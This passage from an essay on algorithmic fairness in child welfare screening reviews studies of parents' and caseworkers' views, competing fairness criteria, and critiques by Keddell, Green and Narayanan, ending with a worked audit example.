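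He wasn't reviewing the AFST, and a hotline score is different because somebody has already reported a concern. Dare and Gambrill think this matters because the call gives the county a reason to look at the family's records. Still, it is inconsistent to excuse racial disparities in the AFST's data on the grounds that an investigation is harmless when the county ruled out investigations for another model because they are coercive. An accurate value of c would have to reflect both the help and the coercion.

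Many people who have dealt with child protection agencies agree with Veale's description. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom agencies had investigated and people who worked in the system. One mother said that after she called a domestic violence hotline for help, the agency investigated her and took her child. She feared that predictive tools would bring more monitoring to poor, Black and Brown communities.

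Of the 32 participants who answered Stapleton and colleagues' survey, 19 disagreed that current predictive models would lead to better outcomes, eight were neutral and five agreed. Twenty-six did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. These figures do not represent parents or workers in general, because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and an organisation that trains parent advocates. They also spoke to few people who had grown up in foster care. But the criticism came from caseworkers as well as parents.

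### What parents and social workers consider fair

In their 2021 study, Cheng and colleagues assumed that an agency would use a model and asked a narrower question. They interviewed four parents and eight people from university social work programmes for about 90 minutes each, using synthetic data modelled on Allegheny's. For each of five characteristics, including the family's race and the child's age, participants said whether a fair algorithm should have equal error rates across groups, flag the same share of each group, or ignore the characteristic.

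| Criterion | Support across all five characteristics | Support for race |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 66.7% of answers | 8 of 12 participants |
| Equal high-risk rates | 43.3% of answers | 6 of 12 participants |
| Ignoring the characteristic | 41.7% of answers | 6 of 12 participants |

Equal error rates were the most popular choice, but many participants did not want to make the model less accurate for one group to achieve them. Some participants thought the question was whether equal rates would be enough to make a model fair, while others thought it was whether developers should force the rates to match. One participant who rejected equal rates worried that the algorithm would be "focused on meeting a number". An agency therefore can't learn much from the percentages about which rule people would support once they understood its drawbacks.

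Participants often disagreed about individual cases too. The researchers showed the 12 participants 14 pairs of cases and asked which case, if either, should have priority. They agreed unanimously on only one pair, in which one case involved a more serious allegation. When two cases differed only in the family's race, most participants thought the algorithm should give both the same priority. But when only the child's age differed, six wanted to prioritise the younger child and five wanted to treat the two alike. Most participants seemed to accept that race alone should not change a case's priority, but they disagreed about which cases were equally serious. Only one participant was Black, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not interview parents with experience of Allegheny's child welfare system.

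People's views on fairness also depended on what they thought screening was for. One participant wanted people of colour to have priority because an algorithm should direct help to people who need it. The mother in the workshops saw investigations as surveillance and wanted fewer of them in communities of colour. Both were concerned about injustice to people of colour, but the first would want them screened in more often and the second less often.

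### When the purpose is in dispute

These disagreements are a serious problem for deriving a fairness criterion from policy. Pennsylvania's law directs counties both to protect children and to preserve families, but it does not specify how many needless investigations are justified to find one more child. A developer who chooses the ratio of b to c is therefore making policy.

In *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection*, Emily Keddell suggests that the aims of child protection are probably as disputed as those of any area of social policy. Countries and agencies differ over whether the system should mainly police abuse, support families or promote children's development. The rights of parents and children also sometimes conflict. An algorithm can make these disputes less visible by building one side's answer into a score.

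Keddell also objects to treating families' rights only as costs to weigh against benefits. A family has a right to due process, and any restriction of its rights should be proportionate to the harm or risk in that case. A statistical score can threaten this right because it depends partly on how closely the parents resemble other families. If b is large enough, the formula could justify investigating almost everyone. A county that accepts Keddell's point would need limits that no expected benefit could override, such as requiring a credible current allegation before an investigation.

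Green criticises the standard approach to fairness for considering one decision in isolation. He calls this approach formal fairness, and it requires only that the decision treat like cases alike. A college that applies the same test-score standard to every applicant is formally fair, even if some applicants attended much worse schools. Green instead proposes substantive fairness, which means reducing the inequalities that exist before the decision and the harm that follows from an unfavourable one.

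In child protection, that could mean relieving the poverty that puts children at risk, discouraging biased reports, and making investigations less threatening. If the two groups' base rates became equal, the main fairness criteria would no longer conflict, and if investigations did less harm, errors would matter less. The approach is appealing because it addresses the causes of the dilemma. But until the reforms take effect, screeners still need a rule for deciding referrals, and a less fair rule will harm families.

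Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, raises a related problem. He asks whether eliminating racial disparity in COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, would make it just to jail defendants for crimes they might commit. Some people would still object because the state would be punishing people who might never have offended. Treating two groups equally cannot answer the objection that an agency should not treat anyone this way.

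Some workshop participants took this view of child protection. They proposed spending the money on families instead of models, giving caseworkers fewer cases, or using the data to judge agencies. One argued that six open cases for a family mean the agency failed to help six times. Others wanted a tool that would advise teachers and doctors when not to make a report.

Participants disagreed about what should happen to the tools. One parent wanted to reform the agencies but abolish predictive models. Two people who worked in the system wanted to abolish the agencies but still saw a use for the tools. Another worker thought models with the right data could reduce individual bias while larger reforms were under way.

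Someone who rejects investigations altogether will not accept a criterion that assumes they are useful. But choosing a general criterion instead is also a political choice. A county that requires equal screen-in rates has decided that narrowing a gap is worth missing some children, whether or not it says so. Narayanan similarly calls the apparent neutrality of technical fairness fixes "a mirage". If a county states the purpose of screening and how bad it considers each type of error, families and elected officials can at least dispute those judgments.

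### General criteria as a check on agencies

An agency that defines fairness by its own goals could choose goals that make its tool look good, or change them when the results are disappointing. General criteria offer some protection. Outsiders can apply the same test in every county without accepting the agency's account of what screening is for. Legislators can also write such a test into law, as a 2019 bill in Idaho tried to do by requiring equal error rates from pretrial risk tools. (The bill did not pass.)

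Public pressure over unequal results has also led to changes. Narayanan cites Amazon, which abandoned a tool for sorting job applications after discovering gender bias, and British police, who changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He doubts that these changes would have happened without outside scrutiny. A difference in error rates is easy to explain to the public, even when its cause is hard to explain.

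Narayanan thinks fairness measures can serve as warnings but never as targets a system must meet. Veale similarly recommends using them in an initial audit, but warns the county not to become "a poster child for statistical fairness". He worries that adjusting a model will distract officials from other remedies, such as consulting groups they serve poorly.

This approach keeps much of the protection without requiring a county to make worse decisions. In the example, an auditor should find out why the original false positive rates, 8.3% and 18.75%, differ. The county may be using one standard for two groups with different levels of risk, or it may be investigating group B on weaker grounds. The auditor can tell which by looking at referrals near the threshold, provided there is a measure of need that does not repeat the agency's bias.

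Suppose the lowest-risk referrals that the county investigates in group B have a 10% chance of needing an investigation, while the highest-risk ones it screens out in group A have a 25% chance. Moving 60 investigations from group B to group A would find nine more children who need one, spare nine families a needless visit and narrow the racial gap. Michigan's screeners may have faced a similar situation, since they investigated Black children more readily than white children with the same potential for maltreatment.
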